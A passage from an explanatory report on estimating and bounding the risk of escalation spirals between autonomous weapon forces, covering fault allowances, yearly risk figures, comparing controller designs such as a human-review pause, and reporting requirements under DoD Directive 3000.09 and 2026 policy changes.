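Both approaches scale poorly with the number of variables. Dividing each of seven variables into ten intervals produces 10 million cells. Of the 12 established test problems that Abate and colleagues list, the largest has 50 continuous variables but is linear, and none of the nonlinear ones has more than seven. Fifty drones, each with a position and a velocity in three dimensions, have 300 variables, not counting ammunition or alert states. Neither a neural-network controller nor a rule that fires when a confidence score passes 0.9 is a polynomial. If the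 search finds no suitable function, the system may still be safe, because one may exist outside the family that the tool considered.

The best way to get an upper bound for an automated force is probably to prove one for a small model like the ladder and then make the real controller satisfy the model's assumptions. For example, a short separate program could count the controller's escalating acts and block any beyond the permitted number. This program would be far easier to verify than the controller, but it can restrain only the side that runs it.

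### Faults outside the assumptions

A bound from runs or from a proof applies only while the model's assumptions hold. Let f be the probability that an encounter breaks them. As with a single known fault, these encounters can add at most f to P, so

P ≤ bound + f.

If a fault with probability 1 in 10,000 lies outside the assumptions, this total is about 1 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times the supermartingale bound. The true figure for the shared sensor fault is a third of this total, but an analyst who hasn't simulated the fault has no basis for reporting the lower figure.

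Estimating f raises the problem of clean samples again. If records show 10,000 encounters without a fault, the 95% upper limit on f is 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to the level of the supermartingale bound would take about 30 million fault-free encounters, and no armed force has such a record. The sum of two separate 95% limits may have a confidence level as low as 90%.

Once f is much larger than the bound, better sampling or a sharper proof makes little difference to the total. Reducing f takes work on the equipment and its records. For faults that nobody has thought of, f can only be estimated by judgement. Leaving it out, as analysts are tempted to do, sets it to zero, which is the least defensible value.

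### From encounters to years

If encounters are independent and each has probability P, the chance of at least one spiral in n encounters is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For two forces that meet 10,000 times a year, the results are:

| Figure for one encounter | Probability per encounter | Probability per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value without the fault | 5.83 in 100 million | 0.06% |
| Supermartingale bound | 1.02 in 10 million | 0.1% |
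| Limit from a million clean runs | 3 in a million | 3% |
| True value with the shared fault | 3.34 in 100,000 | 28% |
| Supermartingale bound plus the fault | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The yearly probabilities with the fault depend heavily on the assumption that it affects each encounter independently. Suppose the fault instead lasts a whole day and affects one day in 10,000. The forces meet about 27 times a day, so a spiral is almost certain on a faulty day, and the yearly probability is 3.6%. If a bad software release makes the fault last a whole year, and this happens in one year in 10,000, the yearly probability is only 0.07%. In all three cases, the expected number of spirals is about one every three years, because a bad year would contain thousands of them if nobody stopped the encounters. A report should give this expected number along with the yearly probability, since the expected number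 doesn't depend on how the faults cluster.

Greater exposure can also cancel out improvements in safety. According to Katz and colleagues, the rate of mid-air collisions per flight hour for jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, but flight hours grew eightfold, so the number of collisions a year fell only by a factor of about 12. If an armed force halves its risk per encounter but sends out four times as many drones, its yearly risk doubles.

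### Comparing two designs

Often we mainly want to know whether a change to the controllers makes spirals less likely. Suppose that when an exchange first reaches rung 10, a forced pause gives a person time to review it, and the person ends the exchange one time in five. The pause then lowers P by 20%, a difference we could easily miss if we estimated P with and without the pause in two separate studies.

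Running both designs on the same random inputs, a technique called common random numbers, is more efficient. Paired runs then differ only because of the pause. With swapped probabilities, 1,000 runs produce about 571 spirals without the pause and 457 with it. The standard error of this difference of 114 is 22 with separate samples but 10 with shared inputs, because runs that reach the top under both designs cancel out. Separate samples would have to be nearly five times as large to be as precise.

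On the ladder, the pause can only prevent spirals, but in an engagement simulation it might also cause some. For example, one side's launchers might wait while the other side keeps firing, then reply to everything at once. The analyst should report the numbers of spirals prevented and caused separately. A pause that prevents 134 spirals and causes 20 has the same net effect as one that prevents 114 and causes none, but the 20 it causes are evidence of a flaw that somebody could fix.

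As with the counterfactual replays, the twins stay comparable only if each random input has its own sequence of random numbers. The altered probabilities also have to suit both designs. If the analyst learned them from the design without a pause, simulations that use them may rarely produce the spirals that the pause causes.

The ratio of two designs' probabilities is often more reliable than the estimate for either one. On the ladder, raising the upward probability from 0.3 to 0.31 more than doubles P, but the pause still removes 20% of the spirals. This doesn't hold if a fault disables the remedy. If the shared sensor fault also cuts the link to the person who decides, the pause prevents 20% of the ordinary spirals and none of those in faulty encounters. Faulty encounters account for 99.8% of the risk, so the pause lowers the total by less than 0.04%.

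The comparison should also include drawbacks, such as the number of real attacks that get through during a pause. Designers of aircraft warning systems face a similar trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms. Katz and colleagues report that changing the rules in TCAS can affect both in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval.

### What a report has to state

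The main American rule on testing such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under its policy section, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, but the section attaches no number to that phrase. A report on escalation risk could supply much of the missing detail:

| What the report should state | Nearest provision in the directive |
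| --- | --- |
| The event, its threshold and time window, and the denominator | A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator |
| The opponent's policy, or the limits on the class of policies | Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries" that take realistic countermeasures |
| The source of each input, and whether somebody measured, judged or assumed it | Methods and data sources must be open to audit |
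| The estimate, method, number of runs and relative error, including repeated and discarded studies | Verification must be rigorous and tests realistic |
| The upper bound, its confidence level and its assumptions | An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability |
| The faults in the model, and an allowance for those outside it | Weapons must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures |
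| The number of encounters a year, and how faults cluster | None in the policy section |
| The software versions, and the changes that would make the estimate out of date | Officials must monitor for changes that call for new tests |

The closest match is the requirement on adaptive adversaries, since a test against a scripted opponent could hardly satisfy it. The biggest gap is that the directive concentrates on failures and unintended engagements by a single weapon. On the ladder without the fault, spirals still happen even though both controllers work as designed, so two weapons could each pass their tests and still be dangerous together.

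The directive also requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with several exceptions. One exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These must still be tested, but they react faster than almost anything else in an arsenal, so they are likely to be involved in a spiral. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Such cases will probably be most common in a crisis, when encounters are also more frequent.

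These rules are due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which may not all become public. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives under the department's new name, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published.

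CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the new version should treat the software that chooses targets and directs weapons as a weapon system, because officials still tend to think of the drone or the munition. An escalation estimate also needs to focus on that software, because the feedback between two forces runs through it and a test of one missile at a time would not include it.

Congress may add its own requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. It would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and require weapons to record how they select targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually replace some of the guesses about how often faults occur. The House version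 was less specific, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
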